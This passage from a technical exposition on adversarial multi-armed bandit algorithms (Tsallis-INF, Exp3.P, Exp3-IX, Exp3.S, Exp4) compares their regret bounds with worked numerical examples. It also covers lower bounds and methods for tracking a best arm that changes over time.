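A loss between 0 and 1 differs from 1/2 by at most 1/2, so the squared quantity in the stability term is at most 1/4 instead of 1. Cutting one of the two terms to a quarter halves the constant in the balanced bound, from √8 to √2. But the new estimates can be negative, and the proof fails if they are too negative. Zimmert and Seldin therefore make the correction only for arms whose probability is at least η².

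When the player does not know the horizon, Tsallis-INF uses a learning rate that shrinks with time. With ordinary estimates and η(t) = 2/√t, Zimmert and Seldin prove a pseudo-regret bound of 4√(KT) + 1. With the less noisy estimates and η(t) = 4/√t, the bound is 2√(KT) + 10K ln T + 16. The second bound has half the leading constant, but its middle term is about 1,150 in the running case. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Proof for Tsallis-INF without Fenchel Conjugates* (Lee and Orabona, 2025) gives a shorter proof that avoids much of the convex analysis, but its constant is 32 because Lee and Orabona preferred a simple proof to a tight bound.

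Zimmert and Seldin also worked out what happens for other values of α. With ordinary estimates and a suitable shrinking rate, the pseudo-regret is at most 2√(cKT) + 1, where

c = min{1/(α(1 − α)), (ln K)/α, (ln T)/(1 − α)}.

As α approaches 1, the regulariser becomes the entropy and c becomes ln K, the same logarithmic factor as in Exp3's bound. As α approaches 0, the regulariser becomes the log-barrier and c becomes ln T, which is larger than ln K unless there are more arms than rounds. The first expression is smallest at α = 1/2, where it equals 4. Any fixed α strictly between 0 and 1 gives a bound of order √(KT), so choosing 1/2 only improves the constant here. The choice matters more for stochastic rewards, where Tsallis-INF also does well.

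### How close the bounds are

The table collects the lower and upper bounds for 100,000 rounds.

| Result | Bound | K = 10 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lower bounds** | | | |
| Auer and colleagues' theorem | √(KT)/20 | 50 | 500 |
| Same proof, best ε | see the formula above | 202 | 2,490 |
| Luck among fair coins | order √(T ln K) | 240 | 510 |
| **Upper bounds, known horizon** | | | |
| Exp3 with losses | √(2KT ln K) | 2,146 | 37,170 |
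| INF, power 1.5 | 15√(KT) | 15,000 | above T |
| Tsallis-INF, ordinary estimates | √(8KT) − √(2T) | 2,381 | 27,837 |
| Zimmert and Lattimore, leading term only | √(2KT) | 1,414 | 14,142 |
| **Upper bounds, unknown horizon** | | | |
| Exp3 with a shrinking rate | 2√(KT ln K) | 3,035 | 52,565 |
| Tsallis-INF, ordinary estimates | 4√(KT) + 1 | 4,001 | 40,001 |
| Tsallis-INF, less noisy estimates | 2√(KT) + 10K ln T + 16 | 3,167 | above T |

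Nobody knows the exact constant in front of √(KT). Zimmert and Seldin report that their constant of 2 is less than 15 times the constant in the best general lower bound they cite. For a known horizon, the constant √2 reduces that factor to about 11. The gap is narrower still in the running case, where the table shows that the smallest regret any algorithm can guarantee is at least 240 and at most 1,414 plus lower-order terms.

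With ten arms, √(ln K) is only about 1.5, and the larger constants of Tsallis-INF with ordinary estimates more than cancel the gain from removing that factor. A player who wants only a worst-case guarantee then loses little by staying with the loss version of Exp3. With 1,000 arms, the bound for Tsallis-INF is about a quarter lower than the one for Exp3, and the advantage grows slowly with the number of arms. The less noisy estimates also give a better bound in a long game, because their extra term grows only like ln T. With ten arms and ten million rounds, the last bound in the table is about 21,600, compared with about 30,300 for Exp3 with a shrinking rate.

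## Making the guarantee hold on a single run

A sender with 100,000 packets to route plays the game once. The upper bounds so far limit the regret averaged over the player's random draws, which can be small because very good runs offset very bad ones. Even if regret could never be negative, an average of 2,146 would only imply that at most one run in a hundred has a regret above 214,600, which is more than the total reward available in the game. A useful guarantee for a single run consists of a failure probability δ and a bound that the realised regret exceeds on at most a fraction δ of runs. The examples below use δ = 0.01.

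### How an average hides bad runs

The importance-weighted estimate of an arm with probability p has variance of up to about 1/p. In the original Exp3, p can fall to γ/K, and γ is of order 1/√T. Ignoring K, one estimate can therefore have variance of order √T, and the sum of T estimates can have variance of order T^(3/2). Auer and colleagues conclude from this that the regret on a single run might be as large as T^(3/4). For 100,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is about 5,600, while √T is about 316.

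Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 in each of the first 30,000 rounds and 0 afterwards. Arm B does the reverse, and the other eight arms always give 0. B is the best arm, with a total reward of 70,000. The player runs the original Exp3 with γ = 0.0116.

By round 30,000, A's weight is about e³⁵ times B's. For a long time after that, the player draws B only through the uniform share, about once in 860 rounds. Each such draw multiplies B's weight by e, so B's weight takes about 30,000 more rounds on average to match A's, and the player earns almost nothing in the meantime.

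The expected regret is still small, at about 2,700, because the player earns nearly 30,000 from A and nearly 40,000 from B. But the wait depends on a few dozen lucky draws, so its standard deviation is about 4,600 rounds, and each extra round loses the player a reward of 1. By a rough calculation, the regret is negative in three runs out of ten and above 14,000 in one run out of a hundred.

The loss version of Exp3 has a different weakness, because nothing keeps its probabilities away from zero. If the player draws an arm of probability 1/20,000 and loses 1, the arm's estimated total loss rises by 20,000. Even if that arm never has another loss and the leading arm has a loss of 1 in every round, the leading arm's estimated total loss takes about 20,000 rounds to rise by the same amount.

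### Exp3.P: a bonus for neglected arms

In both cases the player gives up on a good arm because its estimated total is too low (or its estimated loss too high). Exp3.P, from the 2002 paper, raises every arm's estimate by a bonus that is larger the less likely the player is to draw that arm. It keeps the uniform share and changes the update to

wᵢ ← wᵢ · exp[(γ/3K)(x̂ᵢ + β/pᵢ)], with β = α/√(KT).

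Every arm receives its bonus in every round, whether or not the player draws that arm. For δ = 0.01, the recommended values in the running case are α = 8.58 and γ = 0.0235, so β is 0.0086. An arm with probability 0.1 gets a bonus of 0.086 per round, and an arm at the minimum probability of 0.00235 gets 3.65, more than any actual reward.

The bonus has to be large enough that the padded total, meaning the estimates plus the bonuses, is very unlikely to fall far below the arm's true total. The argument is easiest with a fixed β of at most 1. Given the past, the squared error of an estimate averages at most 1/pᵢ. Since eᵃ ≤ 1 + a + a² for a ≤ 1,

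E[exp(β(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ − β/pᵢ))] ≤ (1 + β²/pᵢ) · exp(−β²/pᵢ) ≤ 1.

The bonus thus cancels the effect of the variance in each round. Multiplying these exponentials over all rounds gives a positive quantity whose average is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, this quantity exceeds K/δ with probability at most δ/K. Summing this probability over the K arms shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no arm's true total exceeds its padded total by more than ln(K/δ)/β.

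Auer and colleagues use a multiplier that changes during the game. Their exponential can then have an average as large as T instead of 1, so their logarithm is ln(KT/δ). The rest of the proof follows the sum of the weights, as for Exp3, and shows that the player's reward comes close to the largest padded total. With probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ 4√(KT ln(KT/δ)) + 4√((5/3)KT ln K) + 8 ln(KT/δ).

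In the running case, the three terms are 17,168, 7,836 and 147, for a total of about 25,150, or a quarter of a unit per round. Most of this comes from the bonuses. Lowering the failure probability δ to one in a million raises the bound only to about 29,100.

On the table with arms A and B, the bonuses stop B's weight from falling below about 1/150 of A's, so B can take over after some 4,000 rounds instead of 30,000. But the bonuses increase regret on the easy table from the section on tuning, where one arm always gives 1 and the others 0. There, a bad arm's probability stops falling at about 0.0085, when its bonus makes up for its lower reward. The nine bad arms together then take almost 8% of the draws for the rest of the game, and the total regret is roughly 10,000, compared with 3,000 for the original Exp3.

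When the horizon T is unknown, Auer and colleagues restart Exp3.P in blocks of doubling length and divide the failure probability δ among the blocks. The resulting regret bound exceeds T until the game has lasted about 310,000 rounds. The bound still implies that the regret per round tends to zero with probability one, so the restarted algorithm is Hannan-consistent.

### Exp3-IX: a constant in the denominator

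For years, researchers widely believed that a guarantee for single runs required frequent uniform draws. Gergely Neu showed otherwise in *Explore no more*. His algorithm, Exp3-IX, is the loss version of Exp3 with one change to the estimate:

ℓ̃ᵢ = ℓᵢ/(pᵢ + c) for the drawn arm, and 0 for every other arm.

IX stands for "implicit exploration". Kocák, Neu and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *Efficient learning by implicit exploration in bandit problems with side observations* for players who also see the losses of some arms they did not draw. *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) calls the method "merely pretending to explore". Uniform draws reduce the variance of the estimates by changing the probabilities, whereas the constant c changes the estimates directly.

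Neu recommends setting c to half the learning rate, which makes c 0.00107 in the running example. The table shows the effect on an arm whose loss is 1.

| Probability of the arm | Plain estimate when drawn | IX estimate when drawn | Average of the IX estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.998 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.9 | 0.989 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 90 | 0.903 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 482 | 0.482 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 853 | 0.085 |

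On average, the new estimate equals the true loss multiplied by pᵢ/(pᵢ + c), so it is too low. The bias is negligible for arms the player draws often and severe for arms the player rarely draws. Underestimating is the safer error because it only makes the player draw a bad arm somewhat too often, whereas overestimating the best arm's loss makes the player abandon it. No single draw can now add more than 1/c, or 932, to an arm's estimated total loss.

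The concentration argument is shorter than for Exp3.P and does not need a cap on the plain estimate ℓ̂ᵢ. The inequality z/(1 + z/2) ≤ ln(1 + z), which holds for every z ≥ 0, gives

ℓ̃ᵢ ≤ (1/2c) ln(1 + 2cℓ̂ᵢ), and therefore E[exp(2cℓ̃ᵢ)] ≤ 1 + 2cℓᵢ ≤ exp(2cℓᵢ).

Applying Markov's inequality as before shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no arm's estimated total loss exceeds its true total loss by more than ln(K/δ)/(2c), which is about 3,220 in the running example.

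To get from there to regret, Neu starts from the usual inequality for exponential weights. Writing j for the best arm, he obtains

regret ≤ Σₜ (ℓ̃ⱼ − ℓⱼ) + (ln K)/η + (η/2 + c) Σₜ Σᵢ ℓ̃ᵢ.

The first sum is the overestimate of the best arm's loss, which the concentration result limits. The last term includes the cost of the bias, and a similar concentration result limits it too. With η = 2c = √(2 ln K/(KT)), the published bound is

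regret ≤ 2√(2KT ln K) + (√(2KT/ln K) + 1) ln(2/δ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. This comes to about 9,235 in the running case. (The last line of the proof before this simplification gives about 6,770.)

| Method | Published bound for δ = 0.01, K = 10, T = 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Exp3.P, 2002 analysis | 25,150 |
| Exp3.P, best analysis before 2015: 5.15√(KT ln(K/δ)) | 13,540 |
| Exp3-IX, known horizon | 9,235 |
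| Exp3-IX, shrinking rate, unknown horizon | 13,060 |
| Exp3.P with restarts, unknown horizon | above T |

The settings of Exp3-IX do not depend on δ, so one run satisfies the bound for every δ. Averaging over δ gives a bound on expected regret of about 5,900, which holds even against an adaptive adversary. Against such an adversary, the earlier bound of 2,146 for the plain loss version covers only pseudo-regret.

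Neu tested the algorithms on ten arms over a million rounds, with losses of 0 or 1. Eight arms had a mean loss of 0.5 and the ninth 0.4. The tenth had 0.6 in the first half and 0.1 in the second, so its total loss fell below the ninth's only after about 833,000 rounds. He varied the learning rate of each method from a hundredth to a hundred times its theoretical value and ran each setting 50 times. Exp3-IX had much lower regret than Exp3.P, and handled the change halfway through over a far wider range of learning rates than plain Exp3. These runs support the method's practical value, but 50 repetitions are too few to measure a failure that happens once in a hundred runs.

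Neu also noticed in several experiments that his algorithms still drew every arm roughly √T times, although nothing forced them to. He left open whether near-optimal play requires this many draws.

### The best possible rates

The best possible regret bound for a single run depends on whether the adversary reacts to the learner's choices. The table gives its order in each case, without constants, for small δ and long games.

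| | Pseudo-regret | Expected regret | Regret exceeded with probability δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious adversary | √(KT) | √(KT) | √(KT ln(1/δ)) |
| Adaptive adversary | √(KT) | √(KT ln K) | √(KT ln(K/δ)) |

Audibert and Bubeck gave an algorithm in 2010 that, when tuned to δ, attains the rate in the last column for rewards fixed in advance. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore proved the matching lower bound in *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (2016). The factor ln(1/δ) fits the loaded-coin argument from the previous section. To find the loaded arm on all but a fraction δ of runs, the player needs evidence of order ln(1/δ) instead of a constant amount. The adversary can therefore give the arm a larger edge, of order √(K ln(1/δ)/T), and still mislead the player on a fraction δ of runs.

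When the rewards are fixed, the best arm is fixed too, so the guarantee only has to hold for the comparison with that arm. Against an adaptive adversary, the best arm depends on the player's draws, so a proof has to cover all K arms at once. Allowing each arm a failure probability of δ/K keeps the total at most δ, but it introduces the logarithm of K/δ into the bound. In 2026, Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni were the first to prove that this extra factor is unavoidable, in *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits*, with a formalisation in the proof checker Lean.

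### Arms whose bonus runs out

The adversary secretly picks K/32 favoured arms. In each round, all the arms share the same random loss, except that a favoured arm's loss is slightly lower. Once the player has drawn a favoured arm 4T/K times, that arm's advantage ends permanently.

With 3,200 arms and 10 million rounds, for instance, there are 100 favoured arms, and each loses its bonus after 12,500 draws. The player can collect at most 100 × 12,500 = 1.25 million bonuses, an eighth of the number of rounds. But if even one favoured arm never reaches 12,500 draws, it carries its bonus in all 10 million rounds, and its total is far higher than the player's.

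To avoid this, the player must use up every favoured arm. The player has time to draw only K/4 arms (here 800) 12,500 times each, so it must identify the favoured ones. This is hard because of the shared random loss, (1 + Z)/2, where Z is uniform between −1 and 1. The bonus is ε(1 − Z²), so losses with and without it cover the same range. No single observation therefore reveals a favoured arm, and each draw provides evidence of order ε² at most.

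The proof compares two worlds that differ in one arm, J, which is ordinary in the first and favoured in the second. It uses the event that the player uses up every favoured arm other than J but does not use up J.

- In the first world, suppose the player manages to use up all the favoured arms. At least three quarters of all arms are not used up, and J is a random ordinary arm, so the event then has a probability of at least 3/4.
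- In the second world, the event requires J to be the only favoured arm left. J is no different from the other favoured arms, so this has a probability of at most 32/K, or 0.01 with 3,200 arms.

If the player usually succeeded in the first world, the event would be common there and rare in the second. Such a difference requires evidence of order ln K, but J provides at most 4T/K draws' worth of evidence, which is of order ε²T/K. The adversary can therefore set ε to a small constant times √(K ln K/T), and at least one favoured arm survives with probability 3/4 or more. The regret is then of order εT, or √(KT ln K).

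This happens on a constant fraction of runs, so expected regret carries the logarithm as well, which confirms the conjecture mentioned in the previous section. Pseudo-regret does not, because the critic has to name the surviving arm before play. Suppose each of 100 favoured arms survives in 2% of runs, independently of the others. Some arm then survives in 87% of runs, but any arm named in advance survives in only 2%, so its average total is not much better than the player's. (A surviving arm also owes its total to the player's neglect, which is the problem that policy regret corrects.)

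The result describes the order of growth and has no practical use for ten arms, because the constant in Bacchiocchi and colleagues' theorem is 2⁻⁴³. This makes the lower bound in the running case less than a billionth of a unit. The full proof uses the construction with expiring bonuses only when there are at least 2³² arms, about 4.3 billion. For fewer arms, ln K is at most about 22, so a simpler construction gives the stated order with that factor absorbed into the constant.

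### Choosing a method and watching it run

Exp3-IX is the sensible default for one long game. It has the best published bounds of the methods in the table above and needs only one extra addition in the code. A rough calculation puts its regret on the easy table only a few dozen above that of the plain loss version, which is about 1,100. Exp3.P is now useful mainly because it shows the idea most clearly. A player who runs thousands of separate games and cares only about the total can use the plain loss version, because good and bad runs largely cancel. With ten arms and δ = 0.01, the two rates in the last column of the table differ by only 22%, so searching for an algorithm with the better oblivious rate is rarely worth the trouble.

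Exp3-IX is used where a single run matters and the adversary may react to the learner's choices. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, apply it to a language model that should answer only when it is likely to be right. The arms are thresholds for a confidence score, and the feedback is a user's thumbs up or down. Later questions may depend on earlier answers, so the adversary is adaptive, and they cite the large variance of plain Exp3's regret as its drawback. Their version also uses each response to learn the loss of every threshold that would have led to the same decision. With 1,000 thresholds and 100,000 questions, this lowers the regret bound from about 26,000 to about 830, ignoring constant factors.

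A program cannot log the player's regret, but it can log how reliable its estimates are, starting with the sum of 1/pᵢ(t) over all rounds for each arm. The square root of this sum is a cautious standard error for the arm's plain estimated total. An arm that spends 50,000 rounds at probability 0.001 has a standard error of up to about 7,000, so an estimated deficit of 5,000 is weak evidence that it is worse than the leader.

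The largest single estimate for each arm is also worth recording. If one draw accounts for most of an arm's deficit, the player may be avoiding a good arm because of one observation. In Exp3-IX, an estimate above 1/c means that the program has a bug or that a loss is outside its assumed range.

A third check is to compare how often the player drew an arm with the sum of the probabilities recorded for that arm. If the probabilities add up to 50, the count should usually be within about 14 of that. If the count is 20, the logged probabilities are probably wrong, though the run could have been extremely unlucky.

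Before a system goes live, its operator can run it on simulated tables with a thousand or more seeds and look at the worst 1% of results as well as the mean. The table on which A's rewards fall and B becomes the better arm is a good test, because plain Exp3's average result there is acceptable but its worst results are very bad.

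## Keeping up when the best arm changes

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 in the first 50,000 of 100,000 rounds and 0 afterwards, arm B does the reverse, and the other eight arms always give 0. The best fixed arm earns 50,000, while a player who switches from A to B halfway through earns 100,000. A player with zero regret against the best fixed arm can therefore miss half of the available reward.

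Plain Exp3 does about that badly, because a new best arm generally takes about as many rounds to catch up as the old one spent building its lead. As in the earlier example where A's rewards stopped after 30,000 rounds, B can catch up only through rare uniform draws. With γ = 0.0116, A's weight is about e⁵⁸ times B's by round 50,000. B needs another 50,000 rounds on average to match it, and the game ends at that point, so the player earns about 50,000 in total.

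### Exp3.S: a little weight for every arm

Auer and colleagues dealt with this in their 2002 paper by limiting how far an arm can fall behind. Their algorithm, Exp3.S, draws arms and estimates rewards exactly as Exp3 does, but changes the update to

wⱼ ← wⱼ · exp(γx̂ⱼ/K) + (eα/K) Σᵢ wᵢ.

Each arm receives a small share of the total weight in every round, whether or not the player draws that arm. With the recommended α = 1/T, the share is e/(KT), or 2.7 millionths in the running example.

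With γ = 0.042, the setting for one switch, this keeps B's weight from falling much below 1/1,500 of A's, so B takes over about 1,600 rounds after the change. By a rough calculation, the player earns about 93,000 in the whole game. Most of the missing 7,000 comes from the uniform draws.

The regret bound depends on how often the comparison sequence changes arms. Auer and colleagues define the hardness S of a sequence as one plus its number of switches, so S counts the segments in which the arm stays the same. The sequence 1, 1, 3, 2, 2 has S = 3, and a sequence that never switches has S = 1.

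The proof applies the argument for Exp3 to each segment separately. The upper bound on the growth of the total weight W gains only a term eα per round. For the lower bound, let j be the arm that the comparison sequence uses in a segment. Its weight may be negligible when the segment begins, but after one round it is at least eα/K of the total. Hence, over the segment,

ln(W(end)/W(start)) ≥ (γ/K) Σₜ x̂ⱼ(t) − ln(K/α).

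(The factor e makes up for the estimate from the segment's first round, which can raise the exponent by at most 1.) In the proof for Exp3, the last term was ln K, because all arms started with equal weights. Here it is ln(K/α), and it occurs once per segment. Adding up the segments and taking expectations gives

regret against the sequence ≤ K(S ln(K/α) + eαT)/γ + (e − 1)γT.

With α = 1/T and the best γ for a given S, this becomes

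2√(e − 1) · √(KT(S ln(KT) + e)).

For S = 5 in the running case, γ is 0.0646 and the bound is about 22,200.

| Segments S | Best γ | Bound | Bound if γ stays at 0.0646 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.031 | 10,700 | 13,700 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 14,400 | 15,800 |
| 5 | 0.065 | 22,200 | 22,200 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 43,800 | 54,300 |
| 100 | 0.284 | 97,500 | above T |

Even with S = 1, when the best arm never changes, the bound is 2.7 times plain Exp3's 3,980 because the algorithm still allows for changes. Beyond about 105 segments, the bound exceeds the number of rounds.

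The regret bound for Exp3.S is nearly the best possible. An adversary can split the game into S separate games of T/S rounds and, in each, choose a new arm to be slightly more likely to give a reward. The player's regret is then of order √(KT/S) in each game and √(SKT) in total. The Exp3.S bound is larger than this by a constant times √(ln(KT)).

A player who would rather not name S can set γ to √(K ln(KT)/T), which is 0.037. The bound is then about 3,700S + 7,100 for every S at once, so it grows with S instead of √S. (The corollary that Auer and colleagues state for this setting omits a term of (e − 1)√(KT ln(KT)), about 6,400 here, which their theorem requires.)

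### Restarts and sliding windows

A simpler way to forget is to restart plain Exp3 every B rounds. In blocks without a switch, the comparison sequence is a fixed arm and the usual bound applies. In each of the at most S − 1 blocks that contain a switch, the player loses at most B. Using the loss version of Exp3, the total is at most

(T/B) · √(2KB ln K) + (S − 1)B.

For S = 5, the best block length B is about 1,930 rounds, which gives restarting a regret bound of about 23,200, only slightly worse than that of Exp3.S. But with the best B, the restarting bound grows like T^(2/3), whereas the Exp3.S bound grows like √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Over ten million rounds with five segments, the bound is about 499,000 for restarting and about 255,000 for Exp3.S.

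If the rewards are random draws whose distributions change only now and then, a player can instead use a deterministic rule that forgets old data. Garivier and Moulines (2008) studied two such variants of UCB in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*. Sliding-window UCB computes averages and exploration bonuses from the last τ rounds only. Discounted UCB, proposed earlier by Kocsis and Szepesvári, multiplies the weight of every past reward by a constant slightly below 1 in each round. A player with a shorter memory has to relearn the arms more often, but is less likely to follow outdated averages after a change. The best memory is of order √(T/(S − 1)) rounds, and the regret is then of order √T up to logarithms. The constant depends on the inverse square of the smallest gap between the best arm and another, so arms that are nearly tied need a longer memory.

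Garivier and Moulines also proved that a rule with logarithmic regret on unchanging distributions must have regret of at least order T/ln T on some problems with changes. A player following such a rule tries an inferior arm only about ln T times in the whole game, which leaves gaps of order T/ln T rounds between tries. If the arm becomes the best during a gap, the player does not notice.

*A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) reports experiments in which the sliding window did slightly better than discounting, and both had far lower regret than Exp3-type methods. This is a good reason to prefer them when the changes have nothing to do with the player. But both are deterministic, so for each there is still a table of rewards on which its regret is at least 90,000.

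Another option is to restart only after detecting a change in the reward distributions. *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (Cao, Wen and colleagues, 2018) adds a change detector to UCB and proves a regret bound of order √(SKT ln T) for S stationary segments.

### Rewards that drift

Counting switches works poorly when rewards change a little in every round. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, limit the total amount of change instead. Each arm's mean reward may move at any time, but the largest movement of any arm's mean in each round, summed over the game, may not exceed a variation budget V. They compare the player with someone who always picks the arm with the highest current mean. The smallest worst-case regret is then of order

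(KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3),

up to a factor of (ln K)^(1/3).

To prove the lower bound, the adversary divides the game into batches and picks a new arm to favour slightly in each. As in the proof for a fixed arm, an edge of about √(K/B) is too small for the player to find reliably in a batch of B rounds. Shorter batches permit a larger edge but use up the variation budget faster, since each change of arm uses as much variation as the edge. With V = 3 in the running case, and ignoring constants, the favoured arm changes about 45 times and has an edge of 0.067. A player who never finds it loses about 6,700. The rate √(SKT) for 45 segments is also about 6,700, so the two models give about the same regret here. The exponent of T is 2/3 because a fixed budget allows more and more small changes as T grows.

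Besbes and colleagues prove the upper bound with Rexp3, which restarts Exp3 after every (K ln K)^(1/3) (T/V)^(2/3) rounds. If v is the variation within a batch, an arm that is best at any point in the batch stays within 2v of the best arm throughout it. A batch of B rounds therefore adds at most 2vB to Exp3's usual regret against a fixed arm. With V = 3, there are 34 batches of about 2,950 rounds, and the two parts of the regret bound, summed over all batches, total about 41,000.

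In simulations of Rexp3 on two arms whose mean rewards followed sine waves, with a variation budget of V = 3, regret grew like T^0.70, close to the predicted exponent of 2/3. The results were averaged over 20,000 runs for each of several horizons from 3,000 to 40,000 rounds. The fit was worse when V grew with T. For V = 3√T, the predicted exponent was 0.83 and the measured one was 0.92. At 40,000 rounds that budget is 600, and the formula gives batches of fewer than 20 rounds, which is too short to learn much, so these runs are probably weak evidence about the long-run rate.

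### When the player does not know S

Exp3.S needs a different γ for each S, but S describes the best sequence in hindsight, which the player never sees. Whether one algorithm can match √(SKT) for every S at once depends on the adversary.

For random rewards with changing distributions, *Adaptively Tracking the Best Bandit Arm* (Auer, Gajane and Ortner, 2019) gave AdSwitch, the first algorithm with a nearly optimal bound that does not need to be told the number of changes. AdSwitch keeps checking arms that it has found to be inferior, and restarts when a check finds a change. Detecting a change of size ε takes about 1/ε² draws. *Achieving Optimal Dynamic Regret for Non-stationary Bandits without Prior Information* (Auer, Chen and colleagues, 2019) explains that the player starts a check for changes of size ε with a probability proportional to ε, and only if ε is larger than the arm's known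 gap. Each draw then adds at most about ε to the regret, so a check adds at most about 1/ε. Checks for smaller changes can add more regret but are rarer, so checks for small and large changes add similar amounts overall.

Many changes are not worth a restart, for example when a bad arm improves slightly but stays bad. Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, count only changes that replace the best arm and add up to a large difference in reward. Their procedure doesn't need the number of these changes in advance, and its regret rate is never worse than the rate based on all switches of the best arm, and sometimes much better.

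Marinov and Zimmert (2021) proved in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits* that no algorithm can be optimal for every number of switches S against an adaptive adversary. A player whose regret is of order C√(KT) against sequences with at most one switch must have regret at least of order (S/C)√(KT) on some problem with S switches, as long as S is at least of order C². This holds even if the adversary announces every switch.

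Qian and Wei (2026), in *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses*, give a simpler construction with two arms and no noise. Arm 1 always has a loss of 1/2. Arm 2 has a loss of 1, except in occasional windows where it has a loss of 0. As soon as the player draws arm 2 inside a window, the adversary closes it. Each try at finding a window adds 1/2 to the loss and never brings a gain, but a player who stops looking misses whole windows. The product of the regrets against the best fixed arm and the best sequence is at least of order ST, even if the player knows S. With S = 20 and 100,000 rounds, a player who keeps the regret against the fixed arm near √T = 316 must have a regret of about 6,300 against the sequence, ignoring constants. By comparison, √(ST) is about 1,400.

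An oblivious adversary cannot end a window in response to a draw. A player who finds one can therefore stay with arm 2 until the window ends, and the extra reward over the best fixed arm offsets the reward lost while searching. Qian and Wei used this offset to match both optimal rates when the losses are constant between changes and the player knows the number of changes. For arbitrary tables, the best earlier method ran Exp3.S in blocks and used a copy of Exp3 to choose the learning rate of Exp3.S. This added a term of order K^(1/4) T^(3/4) to the regret bound. In the running case, that term is 10,000.

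Zhang (September 2026), in *Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary*, settled the question with a single algorithm whose expected regret is of order √(SKT) · ln⁴T for every S. The algorithm starts Exp3.S at a low learning rate and runs tests in a random half of the rounds. In these tests, small auxiliary learners work on intervals of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds, and shift some probability towards arms that seem to beat the main learner on those intervals. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of the reward gained from these shifts. When the gain is large enough to offset the added regret of a faster learner, it doubles the main learning rate and restarts. It therefore never has to estimate S or find the switches.

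For now this result matters only in theory. The factor ln⁴T is about 17,600 for 100,000 rounds, and even with a leading constant of 1, the bound for ten arms falls below T only in games of several trillion rounds. The impossibility result is specific to choosing among a finite set of arms. *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret for Unconstrained Linear Bandits* (2026) matches the best rate for an unknown number of changes even against an adaptive adversary, but in its setting the player may choose a vector of any length in d-dimensional space.

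### Exp4: competing with a pool of strategies

Changes in the best arm often follow a pattern, such as one route being fast by day and another by night. A player who can write down some candidate patterns can compete with the best of them directly. Auer and colleagues' Exp4 takes a pool of N strategies, which they call experts. In each round, before the draw, strategy i recommends a probability ξᵢⱼ for each arm j. It may base this on the time, on past rewards or on any other information. The algorithm keeps one weight per strategy, starting at 1, and in each round the player does the following:

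1. Average the recommendations in proportion to the weights, and mix in the uniform share: pⱼ = (1 − γ) Σᵢ wᵢξᵢⱼ / Σᵢ wᵢ + γ/K.
2. Draw an arm, receive its reward and compute the importance-weighted estimates x̂ⱼ as in Exp3.
3. Give each strategy the estimate ŷᵢ = Σⱼ ξᵢⱼx̂ⱼ, which is the reward it would have expected from its own recommendation.
4. Multiply each weight wᵢ by exp(γŷᵢ/K).

Suppose the player draws arm 2 with probability 0.25 and receives a reward of 0.5, so that x̂₂ is 2. This single draw provides an estimate for every strategy: 2 for one that recommended arm 2 with certainty, 0.6 for one that gave it probability 0.3, and 0 for one that gave it probability 0.

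This is why the number of strategies has so little effect on the regret. If the player ran Exp3 with each strategy as an arm, each draw would test only one strategy, and the bound would be of order √(NT ln N). In Exp4 the noise in the estimates depends on how rarely the player draws an *arm*, and there are only K of those. In the proof, the weighted sum of squared estimates over all N strategies is at most x̂/(1 − γ) for the drawn arm, much as in Exp3. N enters only through the starting weights, since the best strategy begins with 1/N of the total, and the logarithm of that share is −ln N. With the best γ, the bound is

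2√(e − 1) · √(KT ln N).

For 1,000 strategies in the running case, this is about 6,900, compared with 68,900 for Exp3 with 1,000 arms. With a million strategies, it rises only to about 9,700. The proof requires that the pool include a strategy that always recommends all arms equally, or that some fixed mixture of its strategies does.

Exp4 can treat each switching sequence as an expert. The running case has about 3 × 10²³ sequences with five segments, but the natural logarithm of that number is only 54, so Exp4 with all of them in its pool would have a regret bound of about 19,300. No computer could store that many weights, however. Exp3.S uses only ten weights and has a bound of 22,200.

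Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice*, determined the best possible rate for a pool larger than the number of arms. It is of order

√(KT ln(N/K)).

Kale proved the upper bound in 2014. In 2016, Seldin and Lugosi proved a lower bound of order √(KT ln N/ln K) and conjectured that it was the true rate. The new result refutes that conjecture.

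The hard case splits the arms into about K/2 pairs and assigns a group of about 2N/K strategies to each pair. In every round, exactly one arm of each pair has a loss of 0, and each strategy guesses which arm of its pair that is. One strategy is right with probability 1/2 + ε, and the rest guess at random. Drawing either arm of a pair reveals which strategies in its group guessed right, but it takes about ln(N/K)/ε² draws to tell whether the group contains the good strategy. The player must examine the groups one at a time, which takes about K ln(N/K)/ε² rounds. If ε is a small multiple of √(K ln(N/K)/T), the game ends before the player finds the right group, and the regret is of order εT.

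The adversary in this proof is adaptive. It changes a group's recommendations only after the player draws one of that group's arms, so the player cannot wait for more informative recommendations before testing a group. The improvement over Exp4 is small for large pools of strategies. With ten arms and 1,000 strategies, replacing ln N with ln(N/K) reduces the square root by 18%.

### Choosing a method and noticing a bad choice

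If the changes follow a known schedule, a pool of strategies is usually best. For example, a sender may suspect that the best route depends on whether it is day or night. "Use route i by day and route j by night" describes 100 strategies, for which Exp4's regret bound is about 5,600. If the 100,000 packets cover 100 days, switching routes this way creates about 200 segments, far too many for Exp3.S to guarantee anything. This pool already includes the K constant strategies, as the cases with i = j. They belong in any other pool too, because they add so little to ln N, though the time per round grows in proportion to N.

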